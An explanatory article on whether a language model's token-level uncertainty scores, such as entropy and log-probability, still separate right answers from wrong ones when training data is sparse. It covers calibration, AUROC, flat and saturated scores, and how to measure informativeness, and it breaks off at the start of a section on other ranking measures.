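# Whether a language model's token-level uncertainty stays informative when training data for a task is sparse

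## What a token-level uncertainty score is and when it counts as informative

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A token-level uncertainty score is a number computed from those probabilities to judge how likely the model is to be wrong. Such scores take little extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, and engineers use them to flag doubtful answers or send hard cases to a person.

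The people who most need a warning that an answer may be wrong are often using a model that has seen very little relevant data, such as a handful of examples of a new task, an obscure fact, or a language with little text online. In principle, a model that has learned little should spread its probabilities widely, which would raise the uncertainty score. Some experiments have found that this happens, and others have found that it doesn't. The score remains informative under these conditions if it still separates right answers from wrong ones better than a random number would.

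### From logits to a score

A model's vocabulary is a fixed list, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw number for each token on the list, its logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

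*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, uses the example of a toy customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Their exponentials sum to about 19.125, and dividing each by that sum gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Many systems first divide the logits by a setting called the temperature. The same logits give the top token a probability of only 0.453 at a temperature of 2 but 0.869 at 0.5, so scores from different temperatures are not comparable.

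Two scores come straight from this distribution. One is the negative log-probability of the token $y_t$ that the model actually wrote, given the input $x$ and the earlier tokens:

$$-\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The other is the entropy, which takes in the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

With natural logarithms, the toy agent's choice to look up the order has a negative log-probability of 0.451, and the distribution has an entropy of 0.963. Both numbers rise with uncertainty, but *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) separates uncertainty that depends only on the chosen token's probability from uncertainty that depends on the shape of the whole distribution. The negative log-probability stays at 0.451 as long as the chosen token's probability is 0.637, while the entropy changes with how the other 0.363 is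 distributed. The entropy falls to 0.655 if a single other token has all of it, and rises to 3.16 if a thousand tokens share it equally.

Most answers run to more than one token. By the chain rule of probability, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the negative log-probabilities add up. The sum grows with length, and a long answer will look less certain than a short one even if the model was equally sure of every token. The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens $L$:

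$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t$$

Suppose the toy agent's answer has a second token with a probability of 0.90, and the three alternatives at that step have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 (invented numbers). The scores for the two-token answer are then:

| | Probability of chosen token | Negative log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
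| First token | 0.637 | 0.451 | 0.963 |
| Second token | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.428 |
| Whole answer | 0.573 (product) | 0.556 (sum) | 1.391 (sum) |
| Average per token | 0.757 (geometric mean) | 0.278 | 0.696 |

Averaging uncertainty across tokens can hide one very uncertain token, such as the year in a sentence about a battle, among twenty easy ones, so some researchers take the maximum instead. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) lists the average, maximum and sum of the token entropies as separate baselines.

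Some vendors of commercial models return log-probabilities through their APIs, but not the full distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) handles this by assigning the missing probability to a single "other" token, which probably makes the resulting entropy slightly too low.

### Calibration and discrimination

Converting an uncertainty score into a confidence between 0 and 1, where higher means more certain, makes it easier to evaluate. A good confidence score has two properties, which people often confuse.

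A confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into groups $B_m$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

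A confidence score discriminates if right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones, whatever the values are. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. For example, if three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

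A confidence score can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of language models in African languages, gives the example of a model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence on every one. Its confidence equals its accuracy, so the ECE is near zero. Across 100 questions, the 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones form 2,100 pairs. Confidence is tied in every pair, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the score can't help a user pick out the right answers.

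*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a simulation of 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. An estimator that gave 0.5 to everything was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.00, but its AUROC of 0.50 was no better than chance. Another estimator picked 0 or 1 at random, with odds that followed the difficulty of the question. It had the worst calibration of the four tested, with an ECE of 0.33, but still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.67.

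A warning signal needs discrimination, and a score without it is uninformative. Calibration is also useful because it makes a threshold easier to choose, but an engineer can often fix it afterwards by adjusting the scale. Grimbly notes that a strictly increasing adjustment cannot change the AUROC, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged.

Another estimator in the simulation reached an AUROC of 0.83 using only the exact difficulty of each question, not the answer. A score can therefore count as informative because it identifies hard questions, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. That may be enough for deciding which cases a person should review.

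### Why one distribution mixes two kinds of uncertainty

A high score can come from model (epistemic) uncertainty, which more training could remove, or from data (aleatoric) uncertainty, which no amount of training removes. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one right continuation, so a spread-out distribution there means the model has not learned the fact. The words "Vänern is" have many good continuations, so even a perfect model would be unsure which comes next.

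The next-token distribution doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because several answers are right or because it hasn't learned which answer is right. If a question has four equally good answers and the model has learned all four, it gives each a probability of 0.25, and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. The probabilities and entropy are the same when a question has only one right answer and the model has narrowed it down to four equally likely candidates, even though three of them are wrong.

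Token-level uncertainty scores can become less informative when a question has several correct answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in matched versions, one with a single correct answer and one that accepted any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). They scored each uncertainty method by how well it ranked answers, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, mean token entropy scored 0.593 on the single-answer questions and 0.405 on the others. The drop varied widely between models, from 0.702 to 0.213 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters but only from 0.568 to 0.541 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They suggest that the small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and so keeps giving it, whereas the large one has learned several and divides its probability among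 them. If that is right, knowing more can make the score less informative, so the score may not get steadily worse as training data become sparser.

The mathematics of the mixture is simple. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines the total uncertainty at one token as the cross-entropy between the true distribution $P^*$ and the model's distribution $P$, which splits into two parts:

$$H(P^*, P) = \underbrace{H(P^*)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

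The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution $P$ is from the true distribution $P^*$. Neither term can be computed directly, because $P^*$ is unknown. The entropy of $P$ can be computed, but it is a different quantity. If a model asked which country Vänern is in puts 0.99 on Norway and 0.01 on Sweden, the correct answer, its entropy is only 0.056 while its divergence from the truth is 4.6. The entropy score therefore shows almost none of the model uncertainty.

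Calibration partly closes this gap. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that for a fully calibrated model, the average entropy of its predictions equals data uncertainty plus model uncertainty. Model uncertainty here is the information about the next token that the context contains and the model's prediction misses. A calibrated model's ignorance therefore raises its average entropy, but not necessarily on the tokens where the model is ignorant. The paper gives the example of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token in the language. Like the 30% model, this predictor is fully calibrated but has learned almost nothing, and its entropy is the same everywhere.

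Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires more than a single distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes the standard approach of comparing several models that fit the same training data. If one model assigns all its probability to Sweden and another assigns all of it to Norway, their average is fifty-fifty, and their disagreement shows that the training data was not enough to determine the answer. If both models assign fifty-fifty, the average is the same but they agree, so the method attributes the uncertainty to the data itself. An ordinary token-level score comes from one model and so lacks this comparison. The division between the two kinds is also partly a choice. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that the same variation can count as either kind, depending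 on the type of model and its inputs.

### Three ways for data to be sparse

Data are sparse when the model was trained on few examples of the task, fact or language in question. The shortage can arise in either of the two main stages of training, which are pretraining on a huge body of general text and fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour.

An organisation that adapts a model to its own narrow job often has few fine-tuning examples. Simeone and Romano cite healthcare, where privacy rules and the rarity of some conditions limit the data, and robotics, where each demonstration takes an expert's time. The model may handle the language and the general subject well but have little practice at the task.

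For rare facts, the shortage of data is in the pretraining text. A model trained on thousands of biographies can produce a correctly formatted birth year for anyone, including someone who appeared in that text once or never.

When a language has little text, a model is weaker at nearly everything in it, including understanding the question. The 16 African languages in Grimbly's study have little usable web text, and models also split them into more tokens than English for the same content. The higher token count complicates any comparison of scores that sum or average over tokens.

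Because different things are missing in each case, a finding about one may not apply to the others. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the textbook prediction for all of them, which is that model uncertainty should rise where training points are sparse. But the same lecture notes include an image classifier, trained on handwritten digits, whose predictions have very low entropy for some pictures of clothing. The rise is desirable, but training does not guarantee it. A token-level score may instead stay flat across all inputs, indicate near certainty on all of them, or vary in a way unrelated to whether the answer is right.

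People already propose language models for health information, legal help and government services in African languages. A common safeguard is deferral, where the system answers the cases it scores as safe and passes the rest to a person. If the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the person receives a roughly random selection of cases, and most of the wrong answers reach users.

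## How training shapes the score, and what changes when examples are few

A token-level score can only be as informative as the probabilities it is computed from, which the model learns in training. Pretraining and most fine-tuning adjust the model's weights to lower the average log loss. The log loss for each token is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this would produce the true probabilities. With few examples, very different sets of probabilities can fit the training data equally well, and some of them don't help identify wrong answers.

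### Why log loss can make probabilities informative

For a context whose next token follows the true distribution $P^*$, the expected loss of a model that predicts $P$ is the cross-entropy from the previous section, $H(P^*) + \text{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P)$. Training cannot change the first term, the entropy of the true distribution. The second term, the divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $P$ equals $P^*$, so the expected loss is lowest at the true probabilities. Suppose the next token is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, its expected loss is 0.611. The expected loss is 0.693 at a probability of 0.5, 0.765 at 0.9 and 1.389 at 0.99. It is so high at 0.99 because the model incurs a large loss each time "no" comes up.

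Real models stop well short of the true probabilities, but they can still be close to calibrated. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor is close to calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably lower its loss on new data. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.8 to answers that are right 60% of the time, replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 cuts the loss on them from 0.778 to 0.673. A deep network could learn that correction with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect a well-trained one to have made it already, though this last step is a heuristic and not part of the proof.

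The theorem covers only calibration. The model from the previous section that reports 30% confidence on every question also meets the condition, because an adjustment could only replace 30% with another constant, and 30% is already the best one.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the argument from single tokens to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. They argue that a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before writing the first token, how likely it is to give that answer. Step-by-step reasoning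 makes that prediction hard, and models that reasoned before answering were no longer reliably calibrated.

Calibration also broke down after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of log loss. This may be because maximizing reward can favour certainty. If "yes" is right 70% of the time and a right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that says "yes" with probability $p$ earns $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$ on average. That is highest at $p = 1$, so even unlimited data would push the model towards certainty. However, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found that fine-tuning on instructions harmed calibration and that reinforcement learning from human feedback left it roughly unchanged.

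### What a finite training set leaves open

Suppose a model gets easy and hard questions equally often. It answers 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The table compares four ways the model could assign confidence to its answers. The last column shows the log loss when that confidence is used as a forecast of whether the answer is right.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Log loss |
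|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on easy questions, 0.55 on hard ones | 0 | 0.77 | 0.443 |
| 0.75 on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.562 |
| 0.99 on every question | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.159 |
| 0.95 or 0.55 at random | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.718 |

In the first row, 63% of right answers come from easy questions and 90% of wrong answers come from hard ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57% of right–wrong pairs and ties in another 39%, so the AUROC is 0.57 plus half of 0.39, or about 0.77. A constant confidence of 0.75 is just as well calibrated, but every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

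Going from a constant 0.99 to a constant 0.75 lowers the loss by 0.60. Learning to tell the two kinds of question apart lowers it by only another 0.12. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from getting the average level right, which a model can do without distinguishing between questions.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides the loss in the same way, into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is what remains after the best possible recalibration, and it falls as the model gets better at separating cases. In experiments on various machine-learning models, the two errors were lowest at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss minimised neither.

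With few examples, the data may not show that the two kinds of question differ. If a training set has two questions of each kind, then about 35% of the time the model will be no more accurate on the easy ones than on the hard ones. With five of each, this happens about 10% of the time. If a kind of question never appears in training, the model's confidence on it has no effect on the training loss.

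Recent work on language models shows that a confidence estimator can perform well on one version of a model and poorly on another. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on modules to estimate a model's confidence in its answers to trivia questions. One module learned from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) taken 10% of the way through pretraining, and another learned from the final checkpoint. On the final checkpoint their AUROCs were similar, at 0.870 and 0.885, but on the early checkpoint the first module scored 0.860 and the second 0.671. The researchers also trained a module on two checkpoints at once, with random labels for the second. Its AUROC on the second generally fell sharply, while its performance on the first did not suffer. These modules were built specifically to estimate confidence,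 unlike raw token probabilities, but a network's own probabilities are similarly unconstrained where training examples are missing.

### How calibration develops during pretraining

Pretraining supplies enough text for calibration to appear early. Zhu and colleagues tracked checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of language models. On ordinary text, the ECE fell very early and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so the model was already calibrated when it had learned relatively little. Calibration took longer on a test of factual knowledge, in which the model had to produce the first token of a name in Wikipedia text. The earliest checkpoints had almost zero accuracy on this task at every level of confidence. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also reports that ECE fell over pretraining in language models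 that learned artificial grammars.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Pythia's accuracy barely improved on guessing, yet its ECE fell for most of training. Larger versions had a lower ECE than smaller ones at similar accuracy, and their confidence values were lower and less spread out. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models are more aware of their own limits. But when accuracy is at chance, better calibration may mean only that confidence has settled at a constant value equal to the chance rate, which is 25% for questions with four options.

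Discrimination has to be tested separately, as Wang, Hofweber and colleagues did. They computed a confidence score by adding up the sequence probabilities of differently worded versions of the same answer. On two sets of trivia questions, this score had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.90 for later checkpoints of three models. The AUROC dropped to between 0.73 and 0.82 when they kept only the questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another didn't.

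They also reused an early checkpoint's confidence values for later checkpoints, ignoring the later models' probabilities and answers. On one of the question sets, this still gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 overall, but exactly 0.5 on the questions where the outcome had changed. A high AUROC can therefore reflect which questions are generally hard more than what the current model has learned.

### A flat score

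When a model can't tell inputs apart, it minimizes its loss by predicting each answer at its overall frequency. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that language models pass through this stage when they train on biographies. The models first learned how common each value of an attribute was across the population, and performed like an ideal model with no knowledge of any individual. Their performance then plateaued before they began to learn about particular people. One proposed explanation is that a model needs several biographies of the same person to discover that the details belong to that person. During the plateau, the model predicts roughly the same distribution of birthplaces for everyone, so the entropy is roughly the same too.

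*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that as a model's entropy rises, its output tends to move closer to the overall frequencies of tokens in text. It also identified individual neurons that move the output towards or away from those frequencies.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar fallback on out-of-distribution inputs. They compared each network's outputs with the best prediction it could make without looking at the input:

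$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

For log loss, this constant is the set of label frequencies in the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions generally moved closer to the constant as the evaluation data became less like the training data. Seven of the datasets were images, and only one was text, a set of Amazon reviews tested with a small language model called DistilBERT. There were exceptions to the pattern, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network.

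Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's signal by learned weights and adds learned constants. In the researchers' explanation, an unfamiliar input produces a signal that lines up poorly with the weights, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants come to dominate the output. When the researchers set the signal to zero at a late layer, the constants alone produced an output close to the label frequencies.

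This fallback can be useful when some inputs are familiar and others are not. If the labels are evenly spread, unfamiliar inputs get high entropy, and the model is also more likely to answer them wrongly. When nearly every input is unfamiliar, the scores are too similar to rank. Entropy can also be low on unfamiliar inputs. If 90% of a small set of support tickets carry the label "routine", a model that falls back on the frequencies gives "routine" a probability of 0.9 for every new ticket, with an entropy of only 0.325.

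A fine-tuned language model's fallback on unfamiliar questions depends on the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions. They measured each question's familiarity by the probability that the pretrained model gave to the correct answer. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread over A to D. In another, the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, while the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

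The second model had no more information about the unfamiliar questions than the first, but its score would look much more confident. Its two-way split has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 1.39 for the first model's four-way split. The level of a flat score can therefore depend on an incidental feature of the fine-tuning data.

In another experiment, Kang, Wallace and colleagues changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data to "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead gave the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the frequency of that reply no longer varied with familiarity. To learn when to express doubt, the model needed training examples that expressed doubt about the questions it found unfamiliar.

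Comparing several models, the approach that Simeone and Romano describe, may not help with a flat score when training examples are few. In theory, the models should disagree less as data accumulate, but Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, observed the opposite in image classifiers with small training sets. They trained groups of ten networks on subsets of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. Above about a thousand training images, disagreement fell as data increased, and it was higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones. Below a thousand, where they call model uncertainty "non-informative", disagreement rose with more data, and its values for right and wrong predictions largely overlapped.

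The effect was not universal. In simpler networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell steadily with more data, as theory predicts, but it also fell as the networks grew larger, which theory does not predict. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) confirms the collapse on a broader range of models and datasets, and proposes that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Such averages would resemble each other, leaving little disagreement to measure. Fellaji and Pennerath left the cause open. If all ten networks defaulted to the same label frequencies, they would also agree.

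The values of a flat score fall in a narrow range close to the overall answer frequencies, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is often very low.

### A saturated score

A large model can also fit a small training set by memorising it. If an input appears only once in the training data, the loss on it is lowest when the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 1, even if that answer's true probability is 0.7. After the model gets every training example right, the optimiser can always lower the loss further by widening the gaps between the logits of the right answers and those of the alternatives. With two possible answers, a gap of 2 gives the right one a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127. A gap of 5 gives 0.993 and 0.0067, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995 and 0.00005. The weights that widen these gaps also act on new inputs, where the favoured answer may be wrong.

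Błasiok and colleagues use this difference between training loss and test loss to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers, which fitted small datasets perfectly, was badly calibrated. Most large language models train on most of their pretraining text only once, so lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new text. Fine-tuning with several passes over a few hundred examples is closer to how those image classifiers were trained.

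In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on general text mixed with a small mathematical corpus of 0.1 billion tokens, which they repeated up to 180 times. Accuracy on mathematical problems peaked at about 50 repetitions and then fell sharply. They also divided held-out tokens by how confidently the original model had predicted them. Loss on the most predictable half dropped quickly and stayed near zero, while loss on the least predictable quarter fell at first and then rose markedly.

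The rise means the model gave less and less probability to the correct token where a warning mattered most. This is consistent with misplaced certainty, but the experiment did not test whether entropy was still high at those tokens.

Low entropy also doesn't reliably mean that the model has learned enough. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) estimated model uncertainty and data uncertainty by running language models many times with random parts switched off. The loss on the true next token correlated more strongly with model uncertainty, while entropy correlated more strongly with data uncertainty. When the model answers a new question, the true token is unknown, so the loss can't be computed. Entropy still can, but it is the weaker guide to what the model has failed to learn.

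Saturation shows up as many confidence values near 1, some of them for wrong answers, along with a training loss near zero and a rising loss on held-out data. The scores can still rank right answers above wrong ones. If right answers tend to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.999, the AUROC can be high, provided the software keeps enough decimal places. The score becomes uninformative when the remaining differences no longer correlate with correctness.

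### An unrelated score

A score can also vary widely for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the answer is right. Token probabilities measure how expected a text is, including its wording. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model asked for the capital of France might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. If the model gives Paris a 90% probability, split evenly among the three versions, each version has a probability of 0.3 and a negative log-probability of 1.20, compared with 0.105 if it used only one wording. Longer answers allow more choices of wording, so a score can vary with length or phrasing even when the model's knowledge is the same.

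Fine-tuning can strengthen these influences. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence measures on six language models and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics), for a total of 216 combinations. The paper describes its results as calibration, but it measures ranking, by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are discarded. A value of 1 matches a perfect ordering and 0 matches random rejection. After fine-tuning, the ranking got worse in 112 combinations, significantly so in 43, and better in 104, significantly so in 47. Fine-tuning therefore made the scores unpredictable but not worse overall.

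The average token log-probability tended to rise during training whether or not the answers improved. From one pass through the training data to the next, Llama 3.1's confidence on a question-answering task rose without any gain in answer quality for 45% of test questions, and rose along with quality for only 8%. The study also checked whether confidence increased with an answer's similarity to the training set. It did for question answering and mathematics, and the effect was small but statistically significant. Similarity to training text therefore influences the score, but this evidence does not show that it is the main influence.

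A further experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After fine-tuning, the average token log-probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.64, depending on the model. It was already a weak signal before fine-tuning or after a single pass, when the range was 0.40 to 0.69. In one example, a model first answered correctly that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it denied this with a confidence of 0.70. The wrong answer is a popular saying, and a model can assign high probability to a familiar phrase even when it is false.

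A score unrelated to correctness is the hardest of the three failures to notice without an answer key, because its values vary as much as those of an informative score. In the two-group example, the random mixture of 0.95 and 0.55 has exactly the same spread as the informative version. The failure shows only when someone marks the answers and finds that right and wrong ones have similar scores, or that the score follows length or similarity to training text more closely than it follows correctness.

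### When related pretraining keeps the score informative

All three failures are less likely when only the fine-tuning data is scarce. A model pretrained on a lot of text about a subject may already separate easy questions from hard ones, so the few examples only need to show it the task's format. This fits the trivia results of Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, whose sequence-probability score reached an AUROC of about 0.9 with five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. In the experiments of Kang, Wallace and colleagues, "familiar" likewise meant familiar from pretraining, and the fine-tuned models kept favouring the right answer on familiar questions.

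A few examples in the prompt can also improve calibration. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) found that pretrained models were best calibrated when they were large and had these examples, and that their ECE was much higher without them. Models further trained to follow instructions had a higher ECE than their pretrained versions at every size, and prompt examples made little difference. The study measured calibration, so it doesn't show whether the examples also improved the ranking of answers.

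*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the amount of pretraining data had little consistent effect on image classifiers' calibration error after fine-tuning, but the effect may differ for other kinds of model.

Pretraining helps only if it covers what separates right answers from wrong ones on the new task. A model trained on thousands of refund policies may be more uncertain when a question about refunds is difficult. But if one company's unusual 45-day rule appears nowhere in its training data, the model has no such basis for uncertainty in its answer about that rule, and it may give the answer most common elsewhere.

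## How to measure whether the score is informative

To find out whether a score is informative on a task, a researcher needs test questions with known answers. This is harder when data is scarce, because there are usually few examples of a rare kind of case to test on, and if the model does badly on them, there are few right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

### The basic procedure

The usual steps are:

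1. Put questions to the model that it did not train on, and save each answer with the probabilities behind every token.
2. Grade the answers as right or wrong without looking at the scores.
3. Compute one uncertainty score per answer, having decided beforehand which tokens to include and how to combine them.
4. Compute the AUROC and a 95% interval around it.
5. Shuffle the scores randomly among the answers, recompute the AUROC, and repeat this a few thousand times.

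A common way to compute the interval is the bootstrap, which draws questions from the test set at random, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Repeating this many times gives a range of AUROCs, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. Shuffling the scores among the questions breaks any link between score and correctness, so the AUROCs from repeated shuffles cluster around 0.5. If fewer than 5% of them are at least as far from 0.5 as the real AUROC, chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

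In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) used both techniques on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Its AUROC on 5,000 trivia questions ranged from 0.760 to 0.847, depending on the model.

Shuffling can also provide a control for training. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to state its confidence in words, and trained a second copy on the same answers with the confidence values shuffled. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774 in the first copy and 0.501 in the second. Fine-tuning on the new output format alone therefore did not make the confidence informative.

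The sampled answers are another source of randomness, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, generated ten answers to each question and repeatedly drew from them. Across these draws, the AUROC of the models' stated confidence had a standard deviation of 0.076 on 60 competition problems and 0.010 on 1,351 other mathematics questions. Every draw used the same questions, so a new set of 60 problems would add more variation.

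### How many right and wrong answers it takes

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error of an AUROC. For $n_R$ right answers, $n_W$ wrong answers and an AUROC of $A$, it is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\, n_W}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen right answers both have higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and is approximately $A/(2-A)$. $Q_2$ is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than both of two randomly chosen wrong ones, and is approximately $2A^2/(1+A)$.

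The table applies the formula to an AUROC of 0.60, a weak but real signal. The last column shows how often a test at the usual 5% level would distinguish a true AUROC of 0.60 from chance. The statistics software company GraphPad computes the standard error for such a test as if the AUROC were 0.5, which simplifies it to $\sqrt{(n_R+n_W+1)/(12\,n_R n_W)}$.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of detection |
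|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.090 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 18% |
| 10 | 190 | 0.097 | 0.41 to 0.79 | 19% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 69% |
| 130 | 130 | 0.035 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 80% |

An AUROC of 0.60 is compatible with chance if it comes from 20 right and 20 wrong answers, but not if it comes from 100 of each. The smaller test would also miss a true AUROC of 0.60 about four times in five, so a null result from it is weak evidence that the score is uninformative. Adding questions helps little if the model gets nearly all of them wrong. For example, a test with 200 questions and 10 right answers is no more precise than one with 40 questions split evenly between right and wrong answers.

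AUROC is also unreliable when accuracy is high, because few answers are wrong. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) compared the confidence of five GPT models on 108 questions each. It reports an AUROC of 0.786 for a model that was right 96.3% of the time and so had only four wrong answers. Each wrong answer accounts for a quarter of all right–wrong pairs, so changing the confidence of one could move the AUROC by up to 0.25. Another model made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined.

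The formula is an approximation, but usually a good one. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the full data on 40 sets of results from drug-screening software. The two agreed closely, and differed most where there were only 8 or 16 positive cases.

It takes still more data to show that a score is less informative on a sparse task than on a common one. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tests on the same patients. Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from 0.90 took 36 to 142 cases in each group, and distinguishing 0.80 from 0.82 took 909 to 3,709. The low ends apply when the two tests give strongly correlated results. Rare and common facts involve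 different questions, so this correlation can't reduce the number of cases needed to compare them.

### Other measures of ranking

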